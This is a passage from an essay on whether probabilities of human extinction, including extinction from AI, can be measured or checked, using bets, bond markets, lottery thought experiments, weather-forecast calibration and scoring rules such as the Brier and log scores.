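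The pessimist might also fail to pay. Suppose the interest rate was 2% and Caplan was choosing between spending his $100 and lending it. If he expected to be repaid whenever the world survived, he would break even at a 35% credence that it would end. If he thought there was a one in five chance that Yudkowsky wouldn't pay in a surviving world, he would break even at 19%. The bet also can't distinguish between causes of extinction. Caplan says he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he couldn't collect after any of them.

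People also bet for reasons that have nothing to do with the odds. Caplan has a perfect public betting record, and the terms required him to announce that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit it to keep the world from being destroyed. This was obviously a joke, but it shows that a $100 bet is weak evidence of what the bettors believe. Someone who accepts a larger sum may want publicity for a cause, or may think that money spent on preventing extinction now is worth far more than the same money later.

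Even without these complications, an estimate like Ord's would barely change how much a person would repay on an advance payment. At a 2% interest rate, someone who accepted Ord's constant rate of 0.18% a year would be willing to repay about $132 on $100 after 13 years, compared with $129 for someone who was sure of survival. Nobody could distinguish that three-dollar difference from the effects of other reasons for borrowing.

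Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. This is a reasonable challenge to someone nearly certain that the world will end by 2030, but a weak one to someone who gives that a 20% chance, because they would have an 80% chance of ending up deep in debt. They may also want to keep their savings and reputation so they can try to prevent the disaster.

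### Interest rates as a bet by everyone

If many people started borrowing because they expected to die, interest rates would rise. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this to infer the market's expectations about AI from the real interest rate on long-term bonds. The bond market resembles Caplan's bet on a much larger scale, because a person who buys a 30-year bond pays now and gets the money back only if somebody is still alive to repay it.

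In a standard economic model, the real interest rate is roughly

*r* ≈ *ρ* + *γg* + *h*.

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer, and *h* is the hazard rate of extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be richer later or expect to die, and either expectation raises the interest rate.

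When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a post, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either AI would not transform the world for decades or the markets were badly wrong. Low rates are evidence against investors acting on a 5% yearly risk of extinction, which alone should add about five percentage points. But Ord's one in six, as a constant yearly risk, would add only 0.18 of a point, so it is compatible with low rates.

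A high interest rate is even harder to interpret. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show that in their model "doom" and "bliss", meaning growth so fast that nobody lacks anything, have exactly the same effect on asset prices. In both cases, owning a bond makes no difference to its owner after a certain date, and only that date affects the price. So nobody could tell from bond prices whether investors saw a 10% chance of extinction or a 10% chance of bliss.

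They also looked at US government bonds around 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, and found that yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. In a simplified version of their model, this could mean that each release lowered investors' yearly probability of doom or bliss by about 0.13 points, that investors expected slower growth, or some of both. The first explanation is hard to believe on its own, because fifteen such falls add up to about two points. Unless other news had pushed the probability back up, investors would have had to start 2023 with a yearly probability of at least 2%, eleven times Ord's constant rate.

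Interest rates also move for many other reasons. The real yield on 30-year US inflation-protected bonds reached 3.05% in mid-July 2026, the highest since the government reintroduced them in 2010, according to Real Investment Advice (2026), an investment adviser's blog. A chart in Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that yields had jumped after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs and again after the start of the US–Iran war. Econbrowser's *Whither Real Rates?* attributes the rise to government borrowing, slowing growth and a loss of confidence in policy. AI can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting extinction or paradise. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote the argument that firms will need to invest heavily to use it, which increases the demand for capital. With so many other causes, trying to detect a fifth of a percentage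 point that comes from fear of extinction seems hopeless.

### Matching extinction against a lottery

Money bets can't measure how strongly someone believes extinction will happen, because a prize has no value to a person who is dead. We can instead leave out the prize and compare two ways the same disaster could happen.

In a thought experiment, someone offers to replace every real threat to humanity over the next hundred years with one draw from an urn of 600 balls, some of them black. If the ball drawn is black, humanity goes extinct. Otherwise humanity survives, and the century goes just as it would have if we had survived the real threats. Nearly everyone who has thought about Ord's table would take the offer if one ball were black, and hardly anyone would if 500 were. A given person has no preference at some number in between. If that number is 100, the person's credence in extinction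 is one in six.

The method works because the stakes cancel. Let *q* be the proportion of black balls, *p* the person's credence in extinction, *S* the value of survival and *E* the value of extinction. The two options are equally good when

*qE* + (1 − *q*)*S* = *pE* + (1 − *p*)*S*.

This simplifies to (*q* − *p*)(*E* − *S*) = 0, so *q* must equal *p* unless the person is indifferent between survival and extinction. It doesn't matter how bad they think extinction would be, or whether they care about money.

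This idea predates de Finetti's book. In 1926 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey derived the laws of probability from people's preferences between gambles, whose outcomes could be anything a person cares about. A credence in extinction therefore doesn't become meaningless just because nobody can pay out on a ticket. But nobody can actually make this offer, so there is no guarantee that a person will take the question seriously. Someone who names 100 black balls to sound thoughtful loses nothing.

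The stakes cancel only if the outcomes are the same in both cases. Someone might picture the real century as one in which AI either kills everyone or cures most diseases, and the century after the draw as a dull one with no AI. They'd be reluctant to swap, and we'd underestimate their credence in extinction. So the offer has to include the same good things if humanity survives.

Many people also prefer known odds to unknown ones. In experiments, people often choose to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. Someone with this preference might accept 120 black balls to escape a danger they'd put at 100 in 600, so the lottery would make their credence look too high.

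In *De Finetti was Right*, Nau (2001) doubts that choices can ever separate a person's beliefs from their values. He objects to theories that ask people to choose between impossible options, such as spending time with a spouse who has died. An urn that replaces all the dangers of a century is surely impossible too. But people do sometimes compare a danger like extinction with one whose probability is better known. A government that can afford only one project might have to choose between deflecting an asteroid with a one in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity and removing the risk of extinction from engineered viruses. If it chose to remove the risk from viruses because it wanted to save as many people as possible, we could infer that it thought that risk was above one in 1,000.

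### Whether any number will do

The Cosmos Institute objects that credences contain no information about the world, and measuring them perfectly would not answer that objection. Anna can price the rain ticket at 60 cents or 6 cents, as long as her other prices are consistent with that price. Someone who gives extinction a 99% chance and survival a 1% chance is coherent, and so is someone who swaps the two numbers.

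The statistician David Spiegelhalter accepts part of this. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, first published in December 2024, he argues that outside quantum physics almost every probability is a construction based on personal or collective judgement. We can check a temperature forecast with a thermometer, but no instrument measures the chance of rain. He asks people for the probability that a coin will land heads, then tosses it, looks at it, covers it up and asks again. Most still say 50%, although the result is now fixed and they just don't know it. Sometimes he uses a two-headed coin, to show that even their first answer depended on trusting him.

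But Spiegelhalter thinks that some probability judgements are better than others. He says that he would be a poor judge of probability if he were 99.9% sure that he could fly off his roof. He would also feel more justified in saying 50% for a coin that he had examined himself and that bounced off a hard floor than for one that a shady character had flicked.

Evidence limits credences about extinction in the same way. For instance, humanity's long survival rules out a natural risk of 50% per century. Known chances also limit credences, by Lewis's rule. We can treat the long-run rate of asteroid strikes almost as a known chance until we learn about particular orbits. Credences must also be coherent, so extinction by 2050 can't be more probable than extinction by 2100.

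These limits still allow a wide range of probabilities, particularly for new technologies. On the subjective view, as Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part I)* summarises it, people start with prior beliefs and update them by Bayes' rule when they get new data. Suppose one person starts with a 1% credence that some technology is deadly and another starts with 50%. Both then see a warning sign that is twice as likely if the technology is deadly as if it isn't. Bayes' rule doubles the odds for both, which raises the first person's credence to 2% and the second's to 67%. After ten independent signs of the same strength, they would be at 91% and 99.9%, which is close enough to agree for most purposes. When events are frequent, evidence builds up this way and the starting point soon stops mattering. With extinction, there may be only a few signs, and people also disagree about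 how strong each one is.

The objection is partly right but too strong. We can often show that a credence is unreasonable, but when there is little evidence, several quite different credences may all be reasonable. Followers of the physicist E. T. Jaynes would deny this, since he held that two rational people with the same information should ideally have the same credence. Even if he was right, nobody has a method for finding that credence for extinction by AI.

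### Acting as if there were a chance

Spiegelhalter ends his essay by suggesting that probability probably doesn't exist in our everyday world, but that it's often useful to act as if it did. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, objects that this makes probability a convenient fiction. De Finetti denied that probabilities are features of nature like mass or temperature, but he didn't think credences were fictions. He thought the laws of probability were the logic of coherent belief, and that a rational person has to obey them whether or not doing so is useful.

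Costa is right about de Finetti, but he may be a little unfair to Spiegelhalter. The "as if" comes just after a summary of the de Finetti theorem that Dawid applied to his list of students. The theorem implies that we should act as if an unknown objective chance lay behind such a list, and Spiegelhalter seems to be calling this chance, not the person's credence, a useful fiction. Schwarz (2025) notes in *De Finetti's Gambit* that de Finetti's account of chance is popular with some statisticians and philosophers but has never been widely accepted.

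The theorem isn't much help either way for extinction, because there's no list of extinctions to apply it to. Costa's claim that the laws of probability are compulsory can't rest on Dutch books here, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. It has to rest on something like Ramsey's preferences between outcomes.

The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks Spiegelhalter is wrong to single out probability. In his blog reply, *Why probability probably doesn’t exist*, he agrees that probability doesn't exist, but only in the sense that straight lines don't. Von Mises gave much the same reply about infinite sequences. But a surveyor who relies on straight lines can measure a field again to find out how far off the geometry was, and nobody can check a probability of extinction that way.

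### What 50% leaves out

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, defends probabilities for one-off events on more practical grounds in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Like Ord, he finds words too vague. We could call both a landing on Pluto and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy before 2050 unlikely, though the second is far less likely. He argues that percentages give us a hundred levels of likelihood that mean the same to everyone.

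Replacing a numerical probability with words can do harm. In 1961 President Kennedy's military advisers put the chance that an invasion of Cuba would succeed at 30%. According to Spiegelhalter, the report that reached Kennedy called this "a fair chance", and the Bay of Pigs landing went ahead and failed.

Alexander also answers people who think that a percentage claims too much knowledge. He asks for the probability of heads in three cases:

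1. A coin that we know is fair.
2. A coin that we suspect is biased, though we don't know which way.
3. Some unknown process with two groups of outcomes, one of which he has secretly labelled "heads".

The answer is 50% each time, though we know a lot about the first case and almost nothing about the third. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, not the amount of information behind it, which we can ask about separately. Similarly, "no" is the right answer both to whether vaccines cause autism, which scientists have studied at length, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has ever suggested.

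The amount of evidence behind a credence still matters. Suppose we toss the first two coins ten times each and both land heads eight times. We'd still give the fair coin a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. For the other coin, if we began by treating every degree of bias as equally likely, we should now say 75%. Two people who both put extinction at one in six can likewise differ in how much new evidence would change their estimates, and only one of them may have much to gain from further research.

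Alexander goes further and says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. This is harder to accept, because it has the same problem as the classical theory. If we split the possibility that AI doesn't destroy the world into "AI transforms the world" and "AI changes little", the probability that it does falls from a half to a third. Alexander doesn't need this claim, though, because, as he says himself, we know quite a lot, including that most technologies don't destroy the world and that the world has lasted a very long time.

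Like the Cosmos Institute, Alexander values forecasters with good records. If Samotsvety, a forecasting team, gives a president's impeachment a 17% chance, an oil trader will do better in the long run by using that number than by using 38%, so Alexander thinks we may as well call it the probability of the event. He suggests that anyone who objects call it a "shmrobability" instead, and gives 20% as his own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100. His argument works for impeachments, where forecasters have a record to rely on, but not for the 20%, because there is no such record for human extinction.

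### Ranges in place of numbers

Some philosophers think that a person with little evidence shouldn't have a single, exact credence. They think the person can have an imprecise credence instead, such as a probability of 3% to 30% for extinction by AI, without favouring any number in that range. We can picture this as a committee whose members each have exact credences that follow the laws of probability. The person is sure of something only if every member agrees on it.

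On this view, Alexander's coins differ because the credence is exactly 50% for the fair coin but might range from almost 0 to almost 100% for the unknown process. In de Finetti's terms, the person has a buying price and a higher selling price for each ticket. With a range of 3% to 30%, she would pay up to 3 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, sell it for 30 cents or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between.

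Using a range of probabilities instead of a single number reflects how little we know, but it makes decisions harder. Suppose a government could build a safeguard that is worth its cost only if the risk of extinction is above 5%. A minister who puts the risk at one in six would build it, but one who puts it between 3% and 30% gets no answer, because the safeguard is worth its cost at some probabilities in her range and not at others. She needs another rule. If she always uses the highest probability in her range, she'll build the safeguard, but she will also have to pay for protection against every other danger that she can't confidently rule out. If she may use any probability in the range, she can justify either choice, so the range doesn't help her decide.

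Ranges can also cost people money. In a version of an argument by the philosopher Adam Elga, Anna's range is 3% to 30% for an event on which bets can be paid, such as the collapse of a certain treaty by 2035. She gets two offers, one straight after the other.

| | Treaty holds | Treaty collapses |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | wins $5 | loses $15 |
| Second bet | loses $2 | wins $18 |
| Both bets | wins $3 | wins $3 |

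The first bet looks good if Anna's credence in a collapse is below 25%, and the second looks good if it's above 10%. Her range includes numbers above 25% and numbers below 10%. If she takes a bet only when it looks good at every number in her range, she turns down both and misses the $3 they would guarantee together. Anyone with a single credence would take at least one of them, since every number is either below 25% or above 10%. Defenders of ranges reply that Anna should look at the two bets together. This works if she knows that the second is coming, but people often have to make one decision before they hear of the next.

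The ends of the range are also hard to justify. If the evidence is too thin to choose between 10% and 12%, it's probably too thin to choose between lower limits of 2% and 3%. We could instead give a single number for making decisions and say how far we expect new evidence to move it. Ord does something close to this when he warns that his figures could be off by a factor of three. The minister can't wait for the committee to agree. If she doesn't build the safeguard because her range doesn't settle whether to build it, the result is the same as if she had put the risk below 5%.

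## How rain forecasts are checked, and why extinction estimates cannot be

Before the minister decides about the safeguard, she might ask how often numbers like these have been right. A weather service can answer that question about its rain forecasts, but nobody can answer it about extinction estimates. The way forecasters produce and check a chance of rain helps explain why.

### What a 30% chance of rain means

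The US National Weather Service defines the chance of rain as the likelihood of a measurable amount of rain at any given point in the forecast area during a specified period. *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* (Marsh, 2007) explains that a measurable amount is at least a hundredth of an inch, the period is usually twelve hours, and the "point" on the service's online map is a square about five kilometres across. On Marsh's example map, the chance over the same twelve hours is 20% in Bowling Green and 41% in Louisville. A rain forecast therefore specifies the event, the place and the period, while most people who quote one in six don't specify all three.

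*Chance of rain explained by meteorologist Autumn Lewandowski* describes two common misreadings of a 30% chance of rain: that 30% of the area will get rain, and that it will rain 30% of the time. The first mistake is understandable, because area does come into the calculation. The National Weather Service office in Peachtree City, Georgia, describes a forecaster who is 50% sure that rain will arrive and expects it to cover 80% of the area if it does. The chance at any given point is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. A forecaster who is certain of showers over 40% of the area would also say 40%. The difference between these forecasts doesn't matter to a person in one spot, but it might matter to a farmer with fields across the county.

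Much of a forecaster's confidence comes from computer simulations. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny error in today's measurements can grow into a completely different forecast a few days later. Forecasters therefore run a simulation many times, each time from a slightly different starting point that fits the measurements, and call the set of runs an ensemble. If it rains in Louisville in 15 of 50 runs, the simulations give a 30% chance of rain. An ensemble resembles the imaginary reruns of the century that Dawid compared to science fiction, except that forecasters specify how the starting points differ and actually do the reruns on a computer.

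But 15 out of 50 is a frequency among simulations. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, point out that treating it as the probability of real rain assumes that the simulation is perfect. In a chaotic system, a slightly wrong model can eventually give very wrong probabilities, even if its starting points are exactly right. More runs of the same model won't reveal the error. Forecasters find it by comparing their forecasts with the weather, and this comparison is the main reason to trust the 30%.

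### Grading a forecaster

Tomorrow's rain is a single case too, and one dry day can't show whether 30% was the right number. Forecasters are checked on their whole record, and weather forecasters have very long records. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) covers 365,282 rain forecasts, each paired with the observed result, from two years in six southeastern US states.

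The simplest check is to take all the days on which a forecaster said 30% and count how many were wet. If about 30% were, and her other percentages match the results equally well, she is well calibrated. How close the match should be depends on the number of days. Over 1,000 independent days at 30%, we'd expect between about 270 and 330 wet ones, with a result outside that range occurring by chance only about one time in twenty. Over ten days, we could easily see anywhere from one to six wet ones, so we couldn't tell her 30% from someone else's 20% or 50%.

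A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In a place where it rains on 45% of days, someone who says 45% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A good forecaster also has discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to the days that turn out wet than to the days that stay dry.

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, measures both. Count a wet day as 1 and a dry day as 0, take the difference between the outcome and the stated probability, square it, and average the results over all the days. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 1. (MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, puts a minus sign in front so that higher scores are better.)

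The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her real credence. If her credence in rain is *p* and she says *q*, the score she should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

She can't change the first term on the right. The second is the penalty for reporting a probability she doesn't believe, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*.

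To see where a score comes from, we can group the days by the probability the forecaster gave. MacKay shows that the average score then splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is the proportion of all days that were wet. It depends on the climate, so the forecaster can't change it. Resolution is the average squared difference between the proportion of wet days in each group and *f*, so it measures how well she separates wet days from dry ones. Reliability is the average squared difference between the probability she gave to each group and the proportion of its days that were wet. Despite the name, a lower number is better, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets zero.

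Suppose Maria forecasts a 20% chance of rain on 50 days, of which 10 are wet, and a 70% chance on another 50 days, of which 35 are wet. The share of wet days in each group matches her forecast exactly, so her reliability is 0. In all, 45 of the 100 days are wet, which makes the uncertainty 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The share in each group differs from 45% by 25 percentage points, so her resolution is 0.25² = 0.0625. Her Brier score is 0.2475 − 0.0625 + 0 = 0.185. Here are her scores beside those of two other forecasters for the same 100 days.

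| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, who says 20% or 70% | 0.2475 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Ben, who always says 45% | 0.2475 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| Carl, who says 10% when Maria says 20%, and 90% when she says 70% | 0.2475 | 0.0625 | 0.025 | 0.21 |

Carl sorts the days as well as Maria does, but he exaggerates. We can learn from his record to treat his 90% as 70%. Ben's record doesn't help us improve on his forecasts, since he gives every day the same number.

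Maria's perfect calibration doesn't prove that 20% was the right number for any particular day. Some of her 20% days may really have had a 5% chance of rain and others a 35% chance. She would still be calibrated, and we'd only find out if another forecaster could tell those days apart and got a better score.

Luck also has a large effect on short contests. MacKay won his mathematics department's tournament for predicting the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup, with an average Brier score 0.002 better than the runner-up's. His rule of thumb is that a clear winner needs a lead of about 0.02, so he concluded that he had probably been lucky.

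### Rain and extinction side by side

None of these checks works for a stated chance of extinction, for several different reasons.

| | Rain tomorrow | Extinction this century |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to count | Hundreds of thousands | At most one |
| Wait for the result | A day | Up to a hundred years |
| Physical model | Tested against the weather every day | Partly tested for asteroids, none for most of the risk |
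| Effect of the forecast on the event | None | People who believe it may reduce the danger |
| Someone to record the result | Always | Only if humanity survives |

The most serious problem is the lack of cases to check estimates against. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Even one test would be too few, because an estimate of one in six is consistent with both extinction and survival.

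Slow feedback is a smaller problem in principle, because if someone made a forecast for each of a thousand civilisations like ours, we could wait a century and count the extinctions. But in practice it stops forecasters from learning. Weather forecasters have "watched their simulations go wrong, sometimes daily, for decades", according to Smith in *Predictability and Understanding of Our Climate Risk*, and a four-day forecast is now about as certain as a two-day forecast used to be. Someone who makes estimates for the next hundred years will never see even one result.

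A tested physical model can partly make up for a lack of cases, and asteroids are the best example. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often larger ones should occur. Stern cites a 2022 calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti, based on the history of impacts on the Moon, which put the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at around one in 300 million. Ord puts it at one in a million. We can look for the reason for the difference, for example by comparing how big an asteroid Salotti and Ord each think it would take to cause extinction. There's no comparable way to settle a disagreement about AI or engineered pandemics, which make up most of the risk in Ord's table.

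Thompson and Smith distinguish "weather-like" from "climate-like" forecasting tasks. In a weather-like task, forecasters have many opportunities to compare the model's forecasts with what happens. In a climate-like task, they don't have those opportunities before someone has to make a decision, so they have to rely on how well the model reproduces the past and on what experts think is wrong with it. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used models to calculate a range that should have had a 90% chance of containing the average global temperature in 2100. Its experts then judged that the real chance was only about two in three, because something the models left out might turn out to matter.

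Extinction estimates aren't the only ones that can't be checked before people have to act on them. In *Clarity before Consensus*, Smith (2014) finds questions like those about climate in reactor safety, waste disposal and reinsurance, where people still have to make decisions. But extinction is an extreme case even among these. Climate models can be compared with past climates, whereas there is no past human extinction for a model to reproduce. There will also probably be people in 2100 who can measure the temperature and tell whether the panel was right, but nobody would be left to confirm an extinction.

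Stern concludes that we have no basis for thinking Ord's values are calibrated. We can add that even a full century of results would do little to tell an accurate table from a badly exaggerated one. The probability that none of the catastrophes happened would be about 82% if every entry in Ord's table were exactly right, and about 98% if every entry were ten times too high.

Stern also suggests treating Ord's numbers as a ranking, in which AI is more dangerous than climate change and climate change is more dangerous than asteroids. A ranking requires less precision than the percentages, but it is no easier to check. We know that Maria can rank days by their chance of rain because it rained on 35 of the days she gave a 70% chance and on only 10 of the days she gave a 20% chance. To check Ord's ranking in the same way, we'd need to see the hazards near the top of his table destroy humanity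 more often than the ones near the bottom. For now, the ranking depends on the same arguments as the numbers.

### What a safe century would tell us

Each year that humanity survives is some evidence against high estimates. Suppose one of two views must be right, and we think they're equally likely. On the first, the risk of existential catastrophe is one in six per century, and on the second it is one in 1,000. If the yearly risk is constant, humanity's chance of getting through 20 years is (5/6)^0.2 = 96.4% on the first view and 99.98% on the second. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds between the two views by the ratio of these chances, which is about 1.04, so after 20 safe years the odds are about 51 to 49 in favour of the lower estimate.

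A full safe century would multiply the odds by 0.999 ÷ 0.833, or 1.2, taking them to about 55 to 45. We would need about 17 safe centuries to be 95% confident in the lower estimate.

With rain, the same disagreement would be settled in less than three weeks. Suppose one forecaster gives a one in six chance of rain every day and another gives one in 1,000. If the days are independent, 17 dry days would make us 95% confident in the second forecaster. A single wet day would multiply the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 167. An existential catastrophe would be equally strong evidence for the one in six estimate, but if it were extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it.

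Safe years are even weaker evidence if the danger is growing. In the example where Ord's risk rises in a straight line from zero, most of the risk comes late in the century, so 20 safe years would move the odds only to 50.2 to 49.8.

Our starting odds also affect our conclusion more than what we observe. Someone who starts with odds of 90 to 10 in favour of the one-in-six estimate should still have odds of about 88 to 12 after a century without extinction.

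The exceptions are very high estimates over short periods. Someone who says there is a 90% chance that the world will end by 2030 is making a claim that a few uneventful years can almost refute. If we start out undecided between that view and one in 1,000, and the world is still here in 2030, the odds will be about ten to one against the 90%. (Some philosophers doubt that people can treat their own survival as ordinary evidence, since they could never have observed anything else.)

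### Whether exaggerated small risks go unnoticed

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the problem extends to other rare events. They compare a forecaster who gives extinction by AI a 1% chance with one who gives it a one-in-a-million chance. The first might have the better record on everyday questions and still greatly overestimate rare dangers. They think no scoring rule penalises this adequately, so even a very long record wouldn't reveal the overestimation.

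Brier scores show why someone might think so. Saying 1% when the true probability is one in a million adds about 0.01², or 0.0001, to a forecaster's expected penalty, the same as saying 51% when the true probability is 50%. The log score is more sensitive to such errors. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If she says 80% and it rains, she gets ln 0.8 = −0.22. If she says 1%, she gets −4.6, and if she says 0%, she gets minus infinity. The log score penalizes the exaggerated 1% about 50 times as much as the 51%, but the expected penalty is still only 0.01 per forecast.

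Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, each predict a long list of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. So does G, except that she never goes below 1%. F is the better forecaster, but they estimate that each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better log score, and a trillion for the better Brier score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

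They give the calculation in a footnote. Call G's lowest forecast ε, which is 0.01 here. The two forecasters differ on only 1% of events, and never by more than one percentage point, so F's average lead is tiny: on the order of ε² with the log score and ε³ with the Brier score. The variance of the scores, which measures how much luck they contain, is about 0.1 per event. For the lead to stand out from the luck, the number of events has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴ in the first case and 1/ε⁶ in the second. These are the hundred million and the trillion. (They leave out the constants. With those included, the log score would need about two billion.)

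This is correct for the contest they describe, but the contest is odd because F and G predict different events. Most of the luck comes from which events each forecaster gets and how they turn out. If F gets many events with close to even odds and G gets many that are nearly certain, G will have the better score. Hardly anyone would compare two forecasters this way if they could give both the same questions. MacKay's colleagues all predicted the same matches. Seismologists also deal with rare events, and *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares forecasts by their average score difference over the same set of cases. Lai, Gross and Shen proved in *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) that this difference approaches the real difference in quality as the number of cases grows, even though nobody knows the true probabilities.

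If F and G predict the same events, they get identical scores on every event with a true probability of 1% or more, and the luck on those events cancels out. Only the rarer events matter. With the log score, F's lead on an event of true probability *p* below ε is on average about

ε − *p* − *p* ln(ε/*p*).

Averaged over all events, including the 99% on which the lead is zero, this comes to ε²/4. The variance of the lead is also about ε²/4. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after *N* events, her average lead has to be 1.645 times its standard deviation:

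ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(ε²/4*N*),

so *N* = 1.645² × 4/ε², or about 108,000. With the Brier score, the average lead is ε³/3 and its variance is ε⁴/3, which gives *N* = 1.645² × 3/ε², or about 81,000.

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts needed, different events (Narayanan and Kapoor) | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Forecasts needed, same events | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
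| Of these, events with a true probability below 1% | about 1,080 | about 810 |
| Of those, events that actually happen | about 5 | about 4 |

The formula assumes that the average lead follows a bell curve. This is only roughly true when so few of the rare events happen, so the real numbers are probably somewhat higher, but they are still around 100,000, which is fewer than the rain forecasts from those six states. If we gave F and G only events with a chance below 1%, about a thousand would be enough.

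Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, finds something similar for forecasts of extreme outcomes, such as the largest loss a bank should expect on 97.5% of days. The difference between two forecasters' scores is known in advance except on days when the outcome falls beyond one of the forecasts. The effective sample size is therefore the number of such days, perhaps about six in a year of trading. Coelho studies ranges and thresholds rather than yes-or-no events, but the reasoning is much the same. Whenever one of the thousand rare events doesn't happen, G loses a small amount that we could have calculated beforehand, so all the uncertainty comes from the few that do happen.

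Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose G says 1% for events whose true probability is one in a million, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's starting comparison. Out of 300 independent events, G would expect about three to happen, but almost certainly none will. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. So their conclusion is too strong for an insurer or a seismologist, who can compare two forecasters on hundreds of rare events.

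### Extinction has no second case

Checking extinction estimates this way would require hundreds of independent cases, but there can be at most one. Forecasters could show that they don't exaggerate the chances of other rare events, such as dam failures, but they might still exaggerate the chance of extinction.

The one case we have can also be scored only if humanity survives, which favors low estimates. If humanity survives the century, the log score is ln(5/6) = −0.18 for an estimate of one in six and −0.001 for an estimate of one in 1,000, so the lower estimate does better, and an estimate of 0% would do best. If humanity goes extinct, the scores are −1.8 and −6.9, so the higher estimate does much better, but nobody is left to calculate the scores.

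A scoring rule is only proper if someone applies it whatever happens. A forecaster who cares about her recorded score, and knows that nobody will record it after an extinction, should state a probability of zero whatever she believes. MacKay describes a payment scheme for earthquake forecasters. The forecaster loses a small part of her fee in proportion to the probability she states. If an earthquake comes, she also loses a much larger sum, which increases as her stated probability falls. If she raises her forecast from one in a million to one in ten, she gives up about a tenth of her usual fee, but an earthquake would then cost her 2.3 times the fee instead of 13.8 times. If she were forecasting extinction, she would never have to pay the larger sum, because nobody would be left to collect it.

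A similar problem occurs with ordinary rare events when the record is short. Coelho shows that if the extreme outcome hasn't occurred yet, a standard statistical test tends to favour the less cautious forecaster by a significant margin, regardless of which forecaster is better. In a study of seven stock indices, using windows of 250 days, 18.4% of the significant results in favour of the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those in favour of the more cautious model. A longer record eventually corrects the mistake for stock markets, but it can't do so for human extinction, because any record that people are alive to read will contain no extinctions.

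Narayanan and Kapoor think that scoring pushes estimates in the opposite direction. A forecaster who says 0% for something that then happens gets an infinite penalty under the log score, so they argue that someone with only a vague idea of the risk should choose the higher end of her range. In a footnote, they say more carefully that under a proper score she does best, on her own beliefs, by reporting the average of her range. That average can be well above the middle value. For example, if she thinks 10%, 0.1% and 0.001% are equally likely to be right, the average is 3.4%. But 3.4% is an honest summary of her uncertainty, and she can't expect to receive the infinite penalty if nobody will be alive to score her forecast. If extinction estimates are too high, the cause is more likely to be something else they mention, such as the kind of people who choose to work on the subject.

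Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody could detect an exaggerated estimate of extinction from its score, but the reason is that humanity has only one case, not that detection would take a hundred million forecasts. A few hundred cases could be enough to catch a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. An estimate that is far too low would be just as hard to catch, because extinction would leave nobody to notice the error.

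## Indirect checks on an estimate

Nobody can score an extinction estimate against the outcome, but we can check whether the forecaster has been right on questions with nearer deadlines, whether her estimates are consistent with one another, and whether she can predict what other good forecasters will say. Someone could do well on all three and still be badly wrong about extinction, so we have to ask how much a good result should raise our trust in her estimate.

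### Records on nearer questions

The largest attempt to compare short-range accuracy with beliefs about extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and experts on the relevant dangers took part over four months in 2022. The 172 questions ranged from events due within two years to human extinction by 2100. Participants made, explained and discussed their forecasts in four stages. The organisers offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted others' forecasts.

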